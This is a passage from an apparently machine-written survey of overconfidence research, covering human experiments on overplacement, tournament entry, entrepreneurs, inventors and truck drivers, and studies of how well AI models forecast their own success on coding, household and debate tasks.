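### Can most people reasonably think they are above average?

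Jean-Pierre Benoît and Juan Dubra (2011) argued in *Apparent Overconfidence* that many of the findings on overplacement don't show any bias. Far more than half of a group can have good reason to think that they are probably in its top half.

Suppose 50 of 100 people are skilled and everyone takes an easy test. All 50 skilled people pass, and so do 30 of the unskilled. Someone who passes and knows nothing else about herself should put her chance of being skilled at 50/80, or 62.5%. So 80 of the 100 people can rationally believe that they are probably in the top half. Now suppose the test is hard, and all 50 unskilled people fail it along with 30 of the skilled. Then 80 people can rationally believe that they are probably in the bottom half. Moore and Healy, in *Bayesian Overconfidence*, likewise derive the effect of difficulty by assuming that people update their beliefs correctly on limited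 information.

This argument undermines surveys that only ask people whether they are above average, but it doesn't justify every pattern of beliefs. In any group that reasons correctly from accurate background knowledge, people's estimates of their chance of being in the top half must average 50%. In the easy test, 80 people put their chance at 62.5% and 20 put it at zero, which averages 50%. So if everyone who claims to be in the top half is at least 80% sure of it, at most 62.5% of the group can make that claim.

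Later experiments tested whether people's beliefs about their rank could come from rational updating. In *True Overconfidence* (2011), Christoph Merkle and Martin Weber asked people how likely they were to fall in each part of the ranking, and the answers were inconsistent with it. Benoît, Dubra and Moore ran two experiments on easy quizzes, published in 2015 as *Does the Better-Than-Average Effect Show That People Are Overconfident?* They found more overplacement than a rational population could show if its members understood what the quizzes were like.

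That last condition matters because, if a quiz turns out to be much easier than everyone expected, people who reason correctly can all underestimate the others at once, and the average belief can exceed 50%. So the later tests show that some overplacement is real, but a particular group may still overplace itself because a task surprised its members. The losses among Camerer and Lovallo's self-selected recruits are harder to explain this way. They played 12 skill rounds and saw how many people had entered the previous round, so they had some chance to notice that the market was overcrowded.

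### Choosing to be paid by tournament

People may also enter a contest because they like competing. In *Do Women Shy Away from Competition?* (2007), Niederle and Vesterlund had men and women solve problems under two kinds of pay. Under a piece rate, each participant earned a fixed sum for every correct answer. In a tournament, only the person with the most correct answers in the group was paid, at a higher rate per answer. After trying both, participants chose one for the next round.

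Men and women performed equally well, but 73% of the men chose the tournament, compared with 35% of the women. The men were more optimistic about how they ranked, but in the 2005 version of the paper, Niederle and Vesterlund report that this difference in beliefs explained only a small share of the gap in tournament entry. To measure how attitudes to risk and feedback affected entry, they added a final choice in which participants could submit their earlier piece-rate answers to a tournament. Nobody had to perform again, so a liking for competitive work should not have affected this choice. A large gap in tournament entry remained after they accounted for all these factors.

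Beliefs may explain a larger share than this. Any question about confidence measures it imperfectly, so adjusting for the answers removes only part of its influence, and the rest looks like a taste for competition. Some economists now attribute most of the gap to confidence and attitudes to risk. However, Lénárd, Horn and Kiss (2023), in *Nemek közötti versengés és önbizalom különbségek*, found that adolescent boys and girls with realistic beliefs about their own performance still differed in their willingness to compete.

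According to the Innovation Growth Lab's summary, Niederle and Vesterlund attribute the gap between men and women in entering competitions both to men's greater overconfidence and to differences in how much men and women like to compete. Excess entry is therefore weak evidence of what entrants believe unless the experimenter measured their beliefs separately.

### When self-selection removes mistakes

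The experiments described so far test whether too many people enter, but a principal may care more about whether the right people do. Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2023), in *Confidence, Self-Selection, and Bias in the Aggregate*, examined this with 2,153 participants and 15 reasoning tasks that people often get wrong, such as judging probabilities, choosing investments and predicting how a sum grows with compound interest.

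Participants answered a problem and then decided how strongly to back their answer. Most did so in groups of ten, under one of three arrangements.

- In the betting market, each person could bet up to 100 points that her answer was right. Those who were right shared the whole pool in proportion to their bets.
- In the auction, the five highest bidders paid what they had bid, and each received 100 points if her answer was right.
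- In the committee, each person could cast up to 100 votes for her answer, and everyone earned more if a larger share of the votes went to the right one.

People who doubted their answers could bet, bid or vote less. Enke and colleagues measured how much this improved the group's result compared with equal bets, random winners or equal votes.

Suppose three of the ten people are right. If everyone bets the same amount, 30% of the total bet is on the right answer. If those who are right bet 80 points each and those who are wrong bet 40, the share rises to 240/520, or 46%. If everyone then becomes more confident and bets 20 points more, the share falls to 300/720, or 42%, which is still above 30%. In the auction, adding 20 points to every bid doesn't change who wins.

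Their model makes this general. If person i is right with probability pᵢ, her confidence is α + βpᵢ, and people bet or vote in proportion to their confidence, the improvement works out as

β × (variance of p)/(average confidence).

The slope β measures how much confidence rises with the chance of being right. If β is positive, self-selection helps even when everyone is overconfident. If it is zero, self-selection has no effect, and if it is negative, self-selection favors the people who should hold back. The benefit of self-selection therefore depends on a kind of discrimination between people instead of between tasks.

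The participants were badly overconfident. Only 28% of answers were right, yet average confidence was 76% among people who were right and 64% among those who were wrong. That 12-point difference was enough for self-selection to help on average. In the betting market, for example, people who were right bet 64.8 points and those who were wrong bet 47.4.

Results varied widely between tasks. The correlation between confidence and being right ranged from −0.13 to 0.39 and was negative in six of the 15 tasks. Self-selection greatly reduced errors about compound growth and about problems that require several steps of reasoning. It barely reduced errors from ignoring base rates (how common something is to begin with). In a bidding task based on the winner's curse, it made errors worse, because people who had fallen for the curse backed their bids at least as strongly as those who had avoided it.

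Across the 15 tasks, the correlation between confidence and performance strongly predicted how much self-selection helped. The strength of this relationship was r = 0.76 when one set of people stated their confidence and others placed the bets, bids and votes. It was 0.93 when the same people did both, though some may have chosen their bets to match the confidence they had just stated. Average overconfidence was a poor predictor (r of about −0.3, not statistically significant).

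In the two-agent auction in the previous section, confidence was negatively correlated with ability. Agent A won because it was more confident than B, although it had the lower chance of success. When bidders are overconfident, the best one can win and still lose money. If both agents had overestimated themselves by similar amounts, B would have won, but perhaps at a price that lost it money. Many of the bidders in Enke and colleagues' auction probably lost money in this way. The average bid was about 47 points, for a prize that was worth 100 points to the 28% who were right and nothing to everyone else.

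It's less clear in which tasks confidence is usefully linked to performance. In a comparison of only nine tasks, Enke and colleagues found tentative signs that the link is weaker when a problem has a tempting wrong answer. In two such tasks, about half of all responses were the same answer, and confidence was almost useless for predicting who was right. It is also hard to guess where self-selection will work. When Enke and colleagues asked 38 researchers, most of them in behavioural or experimental economics, to predict the results for seven of the tasks, the typical forecast overestimated how much the auction would help and underestimated how much the tasks differed. Enke and colleagues recommend measuring the link directly, by asking people how sure they are and comparing their answers with the results. A principal could do the same with a group of AI agents before letting them bid.

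## Field evidence on ventures, inventions and occupations

A participant in Camerer and Lovallo's market game could lose $10 in a round. People who open a business risk far more, so they have stronger reasons to judge their chances carefully. In *Entrepreneurs' Perceived Chances for Success*, Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg (1988) surveyed 2,994 new American business owners. About two thirds had started their firms, and most of the others had bought them. Half had invested at least $20,000, and the typical owner worked 60 hours a week or more. Each owner rated the odds of success out of 10, first for their own business and then for any business like it.

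| Rating | Own business | Any business like it |
|---|---|---|
| 7 out of 10 or better | 81% of owners | 39% of owners |
| 10 out of 10 | 33% of owners | 11% of owners |
| Average | 8.1 | 5.9 |

Only 5% of owners gave their own business worse odds than similar ones, while 68% gave it better odds.

### What the survey leaves open

Earlier studies had found that between 50% and 71% of new businesses closed or changed hands within five years, so Cooper and colleagues expected a realistic owner to put the odds of success at 5 out of 10 at most. That standard is too harsh, because it counts an owner who sells a thriving shop as a failure. Hogarth and Karelaia cite later figures in which about half of new firms closed within four years, but the owners regarded only two thirds of those closures as unsuccessful, which makes the failure rate about 33%. An average forecast of 81% still looks too high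 against a success rate of 67%, but the gap is about 14 percentage points rather than at least 31.

The bigger problem is that Cooper and colleagues didn't yet know how these businesses had done, so we can't tell whether the owners who answered 10 out of 10 succeeded more often than those who answered 5, or which owners were wrong. Instead, Cooper and colleagues checked whether the ratings were related to nine characteristics that earlier research had linked to success, such as education, experience and starting capital. The nine explained only 1% of the variation in owners' ratings of their own businesses. This suggests poor discrimination, though an owner may know useful things that such lists leave out, such as how busy the street is.

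By the time of the survey, the typical owner had been in business for a year, so the sample excluded many people who had already failed. People also tend to talk up a choice after making it, which Cooper and colleagues consider a likely reason for the high ratings. If so, some of the owners' confidence came from opening the business and can't explain why they opened it.

A study by Dawson and colleagues avoids this problem by measuring optimism before people started a business, when it couldn't have been a way of justifying the business. *Seeking the Roots of Entrepreneurship* (Åstebro, Herz and colleagues, 2014), a review of why people start businesses, describes the study. It compared British employees' forecasts of their own finances with what happened, then followed those who later became self-employed. Those who had been too optimistic as employees earned less from self-employment, on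 average, than those who had been pessimistic.

### Reasons to enter a risky business

A person can have accurate beliefs and still start a business that will probably fail. Suppose a chef pays $20,000 to run a café for a trial year. There is a one in four chance that the café turns out to be worth $100,000, and otherwise she closes it. On average she gains $5,000, even though three out of four such cafés close. The value of being able to continue only if the trial goes well is called option value.

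Some people may also accept poor average returns for a small chance of a very large one. Åstebro (2003), in *The Return to Independent Invention*, calculated the returns on 1,091 inventions whose Canadian inventors had sought an outside assessment. Only 75 reached the market. Of those, 60% lost money, while six returned more than 1,400%. Someone who had invested in all 1,091 would have earned 11.4% a year, more than a safe investment would have paid but less than the long-run return on high-risk securities or early-stage venture capital funds. An inventor usually can't spread the risk this way, and has about a 1 in 180 chance of a return above 1,400%.

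Those figures could mean that inventors overestimated their chances, or that they knew the odds and liked them. Laboratory evidence suggests that people find such odds attractive. For *Skewness seeking* (2015), Åstebro, Mata and Santos-Pinto gave students and executives choices between lotteries with known probabilities, so skill could not affect the outcome. Both groups took more risks when a lottery offered a small chance of a large prize. The experimenters found no sign that people enjoyed risk for its own sake. According to *Seeking the Roots of Entrepreneurship*, the choices fit a general optimism, in which people act as if good outcomes were more likely than stated. This is a kind of error that doesn't involve misjudging one's own ability.

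Evidence is mixed on whether entrepreneurs tolerate more risk than other people. Norwegians with riskier share portfolios were more likely to start firms. But when Holm, Opper and Nee offered real-money gambles to 700 Chinese entrepreneurs and 200 other people, the two groups made similar choices.

Independence is another possible reward. One American study in the same review estimated that the lifetime earnings of people who had been self-employed for ten years were 35% lower than they could have been as employees. Many economists think people willingly give up this income to be their own boss. In experiments, participants have given up between 8% and 17% of their expected earnings to keep control of a decision, so a taste for control could explain a good part of the gap. But overconfidence would also lower earnings, so the gap alone can't show how much income people would give up for independence.

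These explanations better account for why people open businesses than for why the owners in the survey were so sure of success. If the chef loves independence or long shots, she can sensibly open her café while putting its chances at 25%, but neither preference gives her a reason to put them at 81%.

### Inventors who ignored advice to stop

*Inventor perseverance after being told to quit* (Åstebro, Jeffrey and Adomdza, 2007) studied 820 Canadian inventors who had paid for help from a centre that originated at the University of Waterloo. Among the inventors the centre advised to stop, 29% kept spending money on their project and 51% kept spending time on it. Follow-up data showed that these further efforts produced little or no value.

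The inventors were more optimistic than a comparison group of 300 other Canadians, and they also overestimated themselves more on a general knowledge test. Only optimism was related to perseverance. After the advice to stop, optimists spent 166% more than pessimists, while overconfidence on the test made no significant difference. The inventors may still have been overconfident about their inventions, because someone can be realistic about his general knowledge and still overrate a device he has spent years building. *Why Do Inventors Continue When Experts Say Stop?*, Adomdza's thesis on inventors assessed by a Canadian agency, also found an effect of illusion of control, the belief that one can influence outcomes that depend largely on chance.

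Past spending mattered as well. Inventors who had already spent $10,000, for example, went on to spend another $10,000. Åstebro, Jeffrey and Adomdza treat this as sunk-cost bias, in which people continue because of money they can't get back. The acceptance rule counts only future costs, so past spending should matter only if it has made the project cheaper to finish or more likely to work. But the pattern could also arise because inventors with more expensive projects would spend more both before and after the advice.

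The poor results are evidence that the inventors who persisted were wrong to do so, but weaker evidence than they seem. If each project had a 1 in 180 chance of an enormous return, a group of 200 would contain no such success about a third of the time. But the centre's advice predicted failure well, so the projects it rejected presumably had even worse odds. Spending time on an invention is also different from spending money on it, since some people enjoy working on inventions they don't expect to sell.

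### Truck drivers who forecast their own mileage

Unlike the business survey, *Worker overconfidence* (Hoffman and Burks, 2020) has a long series of forecasts from the same people and a record of how each one turned out. It followed 895 newly trained long-haul drivers at a large American trucking company that paid by the mile. Every week for up to two years, each driver received a message on the truck's computer asking how many paid miles they expected to run in the next pay week. Company records supplied the actual figure.

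At first, drivers overestimated their mileage by about 500 miles a week, or 25% of what they actually drove. After 100 weeks, the average forecast was still 150 to 200 miles too high. Drivers differed a lot, and some were well calibrated. Forecasts exceeded actual mileage in 65% of cases. Weekly mileage depended on weather, traffic and the loads the company assigned, so even overconfident drivers sometimes beat their forecasts.

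Drivers' forecasts only weakly predicted how far they drove. On average, if one driver's forecast was 100 miles higher than a colleague's, that driver covered about 15 more miles. When an individual driver's forecast rose by 100 miles, their actual mileage rose by about 8. Hoffman and Burks think that carelessly reported forecasts weakened both relationships.

Drivers answered only 28% of the messages, and 38% never answered any, so the error might be limited to an unusual group. Its slow decline might also reflect changes in who was still driving. But the pattern was similar among drivers who stayed for at least 75 weeks and answered at least once, and adjusting for drivers' different response rates changed little.

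Drivers might have been reporting what they hoped for rather than what they expected. They had little reason to impress their employer, since the researchers had promised not to show it the answers. To test whether drivers would be more realistic with money at stake, Hoffman and Burks ran an experiment with 272 drivers at a second company. They paid some of them up to $10 a week for accurate forecasts, and later up to $50. Neither payment had a significant effect. Drivers overestimated by 250 miles on average. The results rule out the $10 incentive removing much more than half of that, but the $50 incentive could have removed as much as 181 miles.

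Selection may explain why the drivers started out too confident. If they chose trucking because it looked like the best-paid of several jobs, the optimizer's curse applies to them. People who underestimated their trucking ability may never have applied. The 500-mile error is therefore weak evidence of how well people in general judge their own productivity. But selection can't explain why drivers were still making the error after two years of weekly results.

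### Why the error shrank so slowly

Hoffman and Burks explain the slow decline with a model of learning. A driver's belief is a weighted average of what he expected at the start and what he has driven so far. After t weeks of results, someone who learns correctly gives his own record a weight of

tA²/(tA² + N²).

Here A is the standard deviation of average mileage across drivers, which Hoffman and Burks estimate at 292 miles, and N is the week-to-week standard deviation for a single driver, which is 708 miles. When N is large, one week's mileage is weak evidence of a driver's average, so he should change his mind slowly.

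The drivers changed their minds much more slowly than this. Their forecasts fit the model best if they believed N was 1,673 miles, which would make a bad week look like bad luck. The model's estimate of their starting error is 674 miles, somewhat above the gap in the early forecasts. The table applies the formula to that starting error.

| Weeks of results | Error left if drivers judge N correctly | Error left with drivers' estimated beliefs |
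|---|---|---|
| 0 | 674 miles | 674 miles |
| 20 | 153 miles | 419 miles |
| 100 | 37 miles | 167 miles |

The last figure is close to the error drivers still made after 100 weeks. Drivers who learned correctly would have removed most of their error within five months.

### How the employer gained

Among drivers with the same average mileage so far, those who forecast 100 more miles were about 6% less likely to quit in a given week. If the same relationship held over the full 500-mile error, the error would lower the chance of quitting by about a quarter.

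This is a correlation, and drivers who already planned to leave might have predicted fewer miles because they meant to slow down. Hoffman and Burks found similar results using earlier forecasts or each driver's average forecast, which makes that explanation less likely. They still describe the finding as an association, because drivers with high forecasts may have differed in other ways.

Some drivers may have stayed because they liked the job. Others may have been waiting to find out how good they were, which is again option value. Drivers who left in the first year also faced a penalty of $3,500 to $4,000, because the company had paid for their training. Hoffman and Burks estimated a model with all three motives, both with and without overconfidence. The version with overconfidence predicted the timing of departures much better, so the other motives don't seem to be enough to explain it.

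Overestimating their mileage encourages drivers to stay only if they overrate their current job more than the alternatives. Hoffman and Burks couldn't test this directly, but they found some evidence that drivers do. The drivers' guesses about what they could have earned elsewhere were no higher than the actual earnings of similar people. Of those who left and answered an exit survey, only 12% had gone to another long-haul trucking job, so confidence about long-haul mileage would have had little effect on how drivers rated most of the alternatives.

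The company paid only for miles driven, so the drivers' mistaken forecasts didn't raise its wage bill. It spent about $2,500 training each driver and had more time to earn this back if the driver stayed. Hoffman and Burks simulated what would happen over 110 weeks if the drivers' initial overconfidence were smaller or absent.

| | Estimated overconfidence | Half as much | None |
|---|---|---|---|
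| Company's profit per driver | $4,099 | $2,747 | $1,142 |
| Driver's welfare, in dollars | $56,856 | $58,461 | $59,448 |
| Drivers still there at week 60 | 41% | 32% | 24% |

Without overconfidence, drivers would be about 5% better off because more of them would leave for jobs that suited them better, but the company would lose nearly three quarters of its profit per driver. Such an employer has little reason to correct its workers' overconfidence, and may prefer a pay scheme that looks best to overconfident workers.

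The simulation holds wages and the training contract fixed. Drivers with realistic expectations might have refused the job at that wage. If the company had to pay more, it would lose further profit and its drivers would gain. But if training became unprofitable, companies might stop offering it free, and some people would never get the chance to become drivers. Hoffman and Burks had data mainly from one company and couldn't estimate how large that loss would be.

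### What repeated feedback corrects

The drivers' error fell by more than half over two years of weekly results. But the drivers saw only their mileage, not how far off their earlier forecasts had been. Hoffman and Burks suggest that showing them their forecast errors might have worked faster. At the second company, they told some drivers that truckers tend to be overconfident. Those drivers' forecasts fell somewhat, but the effect seemed to fade.

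Some people may learn slowly because they misremember their results. Huffman, Raymond and Shvets (2022), in *Persistent Overconfidence and Biased Memory*, studied managers who competed in repeated tournaments and learned their relative performance each time. The managers still predicted better results than they got. Those who had done badly tended to remember a better result, and those with the most flattering memories were the most likely to be overconfident about the next tournament. An AI agent with a complete log of its results wouldn't need to rely on memory, though it could still give the log too little weight.

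Experiments reviewed by Santos-Pinto and de la Rosa point to similar problems. In one, people received feedback about their rank on an intelligence test. Bad news lowered their opinion of themselves at first, but a month later only good news still had an effect. In another, feedback made people more accurate about how they had done on a quiz but didn't improve their forecasts for the next one. Some experiments find that people respond more strongly to good news from the start, but others find equal responses or a stronger response to bad news.

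Truck drivers get a new result every week, whereas a founder may get only one, after the money is gone. Feedback also stops when someone leaves. A driver who overestimates his mileage and stays will gradually discover his mistake, but one who underestimates it and quits gets no further results that could correct him.

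## Tests of whether AI models can predict their own success

Hoffman and Burks collected truck drivers' forecasts for up to two years, but the drivers ignored most of the messages asking for them. A language model, by contrast, almost always replies. Researchers can also have it attempt every task, including those it would have declined, so the results aren't limited to tasks it chose.

### Forecasts before the work starts

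Barkan and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama models on 1,140 short Python tasks from the BigCodeBench benchmark. Each model first saw a task and had to reply with only a percentage, its estimated chance of writing a correct solution in one attempt. The instructions warned that failing the task later would be a very serious mistake. The model then wrote the program in a separate conversation.

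Every model overestimated its success rate, but most were better than chance at distinguishing tasks they would solve from tasks they would fail. More capable GPT and Llama models were not clearly better than weaker ones on either measure. More capable Claude models overestimated less and seemed better at distinguishing the tasks, though most of them were still worse at this than several GPT and Llama models.

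Barkan and colleagues turned off hidden reasoning in Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 4.5, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.1 for these forecasts, because a model could otherwise solve the whole task before predicting whether it would succeed. An agent allowed to reason first might predict more accurately.

Newer models also overestimate their success on longer tasks. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) asked three models to forecast their success on command-line jobs, such as configuring a system or repairing a code repository. Each model then attempted every task 32 times, which gives a much better estimate of its chance of success than a single attempt would. GLM-5.2 is a leading open-weight model, while Tmax-9B and Qwen3.5-9B are small enough to run on a consumer device. Each forecast in the table is the success rate plus the reported overestimation.

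| Benchmark | Model | Average forecast | Success rate | Overestimation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenThoughts-TBLite | GLM-5.2 | 86% | 73% | 13 points |
| | Tmax-9B | 77% | 55% | 22 points |
| | Qwen3.5-9B | 80% | 42% | 38 points |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (harder) | GLM-5.2 | 77% | 62% | 15 points |
| | Tmax-9B | 56% | 32% | 24 points |
| | Qwen3.5-9B | 63% | 22% | 41 points |

On the easier benchmark, the three models' forecasts are within nine points of each other, while their success rates span 31 points. GLM-5.2 is therefore less overconfident mainly because it succeeds more often, rather than because it makes lower forecasts. Tmax-9B is a version of Qwen3.5-9B with further training for such tasks, and that training seems to have raised its success rate much more than it changed its forecasts. On one task, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both forecast an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 succeeded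 in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

### Hard and easy tasks

Moore and Healy found that people overestimate themselves on hard quizzes and slightly underestimate themselves on easy ones. Language models show a similar pattern when they answer questions. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), Michael, BenShushan and colleagues tested eleven models, from Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3. The models were 88% confident on average and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law school admission test, but nearly all were underconfident on easier science questions.

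Those tests vary in both subject and difficulty, so Michael and colleagues also built one that varies only in difficulty. The model is given a person's sex and minimum age, guesses the age at which the person died, and estimates the probability that this guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. The true probability comes from American life tables. At the hardest level, the average stated probability was 34%, while the true probability was 10%.

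Michael and colleagues measured how steeply each model's overconfidence rose with difficulty. A slope of 1 means, roughly, that confidence doesn't change with difficulty. The slope was 0.996 for Claude Haiku 3, 0.60 for GPT-4o and 0.09 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The five reasoning models averaged 0.17, and the six others averaged 0.73.

Reasoning models may still be overconfident on agentic work, where difficulty is harder to see. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) compared a standard set of tasks with a hard one, and all twelve models overestimated themselves more on the hard set. GPT-OSS-20B, for example, overestimated itself by 42 points on the hard set and 17 on the standard one. Underconfidence on easy jobs rarely changes an agent's decision when the price is fixed, so most of the damage comes from overconfidence on hard ones.

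### Forecasts during the work

An agent should be able to judge its chances better after reading the code and seeing the results of its first attempts. Barkan and colleagues tested this on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real problems in software projects. Five OpenAI models and five Claude models could each make up to 70 tool calls, such as running a command, on each task. After every call, the model estimated its chance of eventually fixing the problem. The researchers told the models that they would be judged on the accuracy of these estimates, not on whether they succeeded.

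Most of the models didn't get much better at forecasting. Only GPT-4o substantially reduced its overestimation, and all the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. The Sonnet models quickly gained confidence on tasks they went on to solve, which at first made them better at telling those tasks apart from the ones they would fail. But their confidence also rose gradually on tasks they went on to fail, and late in the work they told the two apart less well than after the first tool call. Several improved again when asked to reflect on their submissions.

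Four of the ten models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1 and GPT-5.1 with reasoning off) were significantly better at telling their successes from their failures after submitting their work than after the first call. Barkan and colleagues were surprised that the models that reasoned before acting were no better than the others, and sometimes worse.

Kaddour and colleagues found that confidence fell as the work progressed. Their 100 tasks came from SWE-bench Pro, where the required changes average 107 lines across four files. One agent did the work, and separate agents running the same model estimated its chance of success. One made its estimate before the work began and could explore the code but not run it. Others read the record of the work a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through, and a reviewing agent saw the finished patch. The table gives the average estimate at each stage, with AUROC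 in brackets.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Before the work | 70% (0.62) | 99% (0.53) | 64% (0.64) |
| A quarter done | 67% (0.53) | 87% (0.49) | 58% (0.62) |
| Half done | 63% (0.51) | 80% (0.64) | 37% (0.52) |
| Three quarters done | 47% (0.53) | 67% (0.64) | 17% (0.52) |
| After the work | 73% (0.58) | 77% (0.51) | 61% (0.55) |
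| After, told to find bugs | 61% (0.55) | 62% (0.57) | 47% (0.64) |

The falling estimates did little to identify failures. Claude Opus 4.5's estimates fell on 97% of tasks, by an average of 46 points when the work succeeded and 38 when it failed. Stopping the agent whenever its estimate dropped below 50% would have discarded most of its successful attempts.

Confidence rose in Barkan and colleagues' experiment, where models judged their own work in progress, and fell in Kaddour and colleagues', where they read a record of someone else's. That difference may explain the results, since *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in one presented as a user's. But the Claude versions, tasks and instructions also differed. Kaddour and colleagues told the agents reading the record to look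 for signs of confusion, which may have been enough to lower their estimates.

Kaddour and colleagues also used 25 tasks to check whether models favour their own patches. On average, GPT-5.2-Codex gave its own patches a 74% chance of being correct and Gemini 3 Pro's patches 51%, but Gemini 3 Pro gave GPT-5.2-Codex's patches 91% and its own 72%. Since GPT-5.2-Codex solved more of the 100 tasks, both models may have recognised the better patches. The models remained overconfident when they judged each other's work.

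More recent models lowered their predictions of success as they worked, but the predictions were usually still too high at the end. *EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had eight models control a simulated household agent through 100 tasks, from waving to cleaning up a stain and then sitting down. The models were GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and MiMo V2.6 Pro. Before starting, they generally predicted that they would complete nearly everything.

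The models were overconfident partly because they misjudged what they had already done. In the later stages, they overestimated how much of the task was complete by 11 to 22 percentage points. In one case, the simulator made the agent drop a piece of bread it was supposed to eat. The model concluded from the empty hand that the agent had eaten the bread, although it was visible on the floor. Reports of progress that hadn't happened also tended to raise the models' confidence in final success.

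### Why a forecast may beat a review

In Kaddour and colleagues' experiment, all three models distinguished successes from failures better before the work than when they reviewed the finished patch, although the reviewing agent had more information. One explanation is that a plausible patch draws attention away from how hard the task is. One task was to add a dark-mode option to a web browser. The agent forecasting beforehand gave a 45% chance of success and warned that the solution needed an exact setting name that was hard to find without outside references. The reviewing agent found the logic sound and gave 82%, but the patch failed.

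Predicting whether a particular attempt will succeed may also be harder than predicting whether a task is within a model's ability. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to forecast its results and tested both abilities. The model could recognise from its first step which tasks it would fail, but it had more trouble telling successful attempts from failed ones at the same task. If larger models are similar, most of the useful information they can give about their chances of success is available before they begin.

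But the evidence that forecasts beat reviews is weak. AUROC compares every success with every failure, and Claude Opus 4.5 had only 27 successes. Moving one of them from the bottom of the ranking to the top changes AUROC by 1/27, or 0.037, so the forecasts' lead of 0.09 is equivalent to moving two or three successes that far. The 95% confidence intervals, 0.49 to 0.78 before the work and 0.42 to 0.67 after it, overlap heavily. Kaddour and colleagues consider it suggestive that forecasts beat reviews for all three models. Three independent experiments would all favor forecasts by chance one time in eight, and these results aren't fully independent because the models attempted the same 100 tasks.

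The household tests show a different pattern. In these tests, AUROC measured whether a model was more confident when its prediction of what it would complete was exactly right. Five of the eight models scored higher after the work than before it, including GPT-6.1 Terra, which rose from 0.74 to 0.86. GPT-6 Luna fell from 0.87 to 0.81. The gains may be because it is easier to check whether a key is on a table than whether a patch is correct.

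All eight models scored between 0.72 and 0.87 for discrimination before the work, well above the models in Kaddour and colleagues' experiment. Some of this gap probably comes from the tasks, since a mixture of waving and cleaning is easier to rank than repairs that are all difficult. An agent's discrimination on one benchmark is therefore weak evidence of how well it would choose among the jobs in a particular market.

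The coding forecasts were also less accurate than a constant forecast of 50%, which has a Brier score of 0.25 (lower is better). Across the three models, the estimates made before the work, after it and after the search for bugs scored between 0.26 and 0.77. A principal who knew each model's average success rate and used it as the forecast for every task would have scored between 0.17 and 0.23.

The argument for letting agents choose tasks depends on their knowing something about their own chances of success that the principal doesn't. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that they do. Models' answers to abstract questions about their capabilities had a correlation of only 0.06 with their measured capabilities. The correlation rose to 0.43 when the models saw the actual test items, but predictions about a generic subject, rather than the model itself, did almost as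 well, at 0.40. A model may be predicting mostly from how hard a task looks. If so, the principal could ask any capable model instead of the one bidding for the job.

### Telling reviewers to look for bugs

Kaddour and colleagues' instruction to look for bugs clearly helped on some tasks. In one case, a patch that was supposed to make a library catalogue return an extra identifier failed. An ordinary reviewer had seen a plausible one-line change and given it an 85% chance of success. The agent told to find bugs noticed that a later step would drop the identifier from the output, and gave the patch a 25% chance.

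This instruction lowered average estimates by 12 to 15 points, but only some of the improvement came from better judgement. GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates fell almost uniformly, so rescaling its ordinary estimates would have worked at least as well. The other two models' estimates fell further on broken patches than on working ones, which suggests that the instruction helped them tell the two apart. Gemini 3 Pro's estimates fell by 5 points on working patches and 18 on broken ones, and its AUROC rose from 0.51 to 0.57. Claude Opus 4.5's AUROC rose from 0.55 to 0.64. However, neither model's difference between working and broken patches was significant (p = 0.18 and p = 0.09). The instruction also more than doubled the cost of a review, from $0.23 to $0.52.

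Newer models vary a lot in how readily they reject work, and those that reject more aren't necessarily better reviewers. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) measured how often models accepted wrong work and how often they rejected correct work.

| Reviewer | Wrong work accepted | Correct work accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 95% | 98% | 3 points |
| Claude Opus 5 | 89% | 97% | 8 points |
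| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77% | 92% | 15 points |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40% | 42% | 1 point |

GPT-6 Astra accepted far less wrong work than Claude Opus 5.5, but it rejected correct work almost as often as wrong work, so its verdicts were nearly useless. The Claude models became better at telling correct work from wrong, though Claude Opus 5.5 still accepted more than three quarters of the wrong work.

### Debates between identical models

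All these tests concern overestimation. Testing for overplacement requires a contest in which the true chance of winning is known. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) created such a contest by having models debate copies of themselves on six policy questions. Each debate had three rounds, and both sides privately stated their chance of winning after writing each speech. Only one side can win, so the two estimates should add up to 100%, and estimates across all debates should average 50%.

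The models were told that their opponent was equally capable, yet their average confidence that they would win was 64% after the opening speeches and rose to 75% after the closing ones. In a second version, they were told that their chance of winning was exactly 50%, and their confidence began at 50% and rose to 57%. The table shows the averages after the opening speech.

| Model | Told the opponent was equally capable | Also told its chance was 50% |
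|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 77% | 56% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 71% | 55% |
| QwQ-32B | 71% | 50% |
| o3-mini | 70% | 50% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 69% | 53% |
| GPT-4o mini | 67% | 57% |
| Qwen-Max | 62% | 43% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56% | 50% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 55% | 49% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 43% | 36% |

When the ten models debated each other instead of copies of themselves, confidence rose from 73% to 83%. In 62% of those debates, both sides finished with more than 75% confidence.

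A debater saw its own latest speech before its opponent's, so it had new evidence about only one side. That could make an individual estimate too high or too low, but it can't justify the average estimate. A debater who reasons correctly will raise its estimate after a strong speech and lower it after a weak one, and these changes should cancel out across many debates. The models seem to have treated almost any speech of their own as evidence that they would win.

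The models were told to argue for one side, so they may also have expressed a debater's confidence without expecting to win. Their estimates were private and the instructions described them as bets, but no money was at stake. According to Prasad and Nguyen, an earlier study of human college debaters found an average confidence of 65%, though people's estimates varied much more than the models'.

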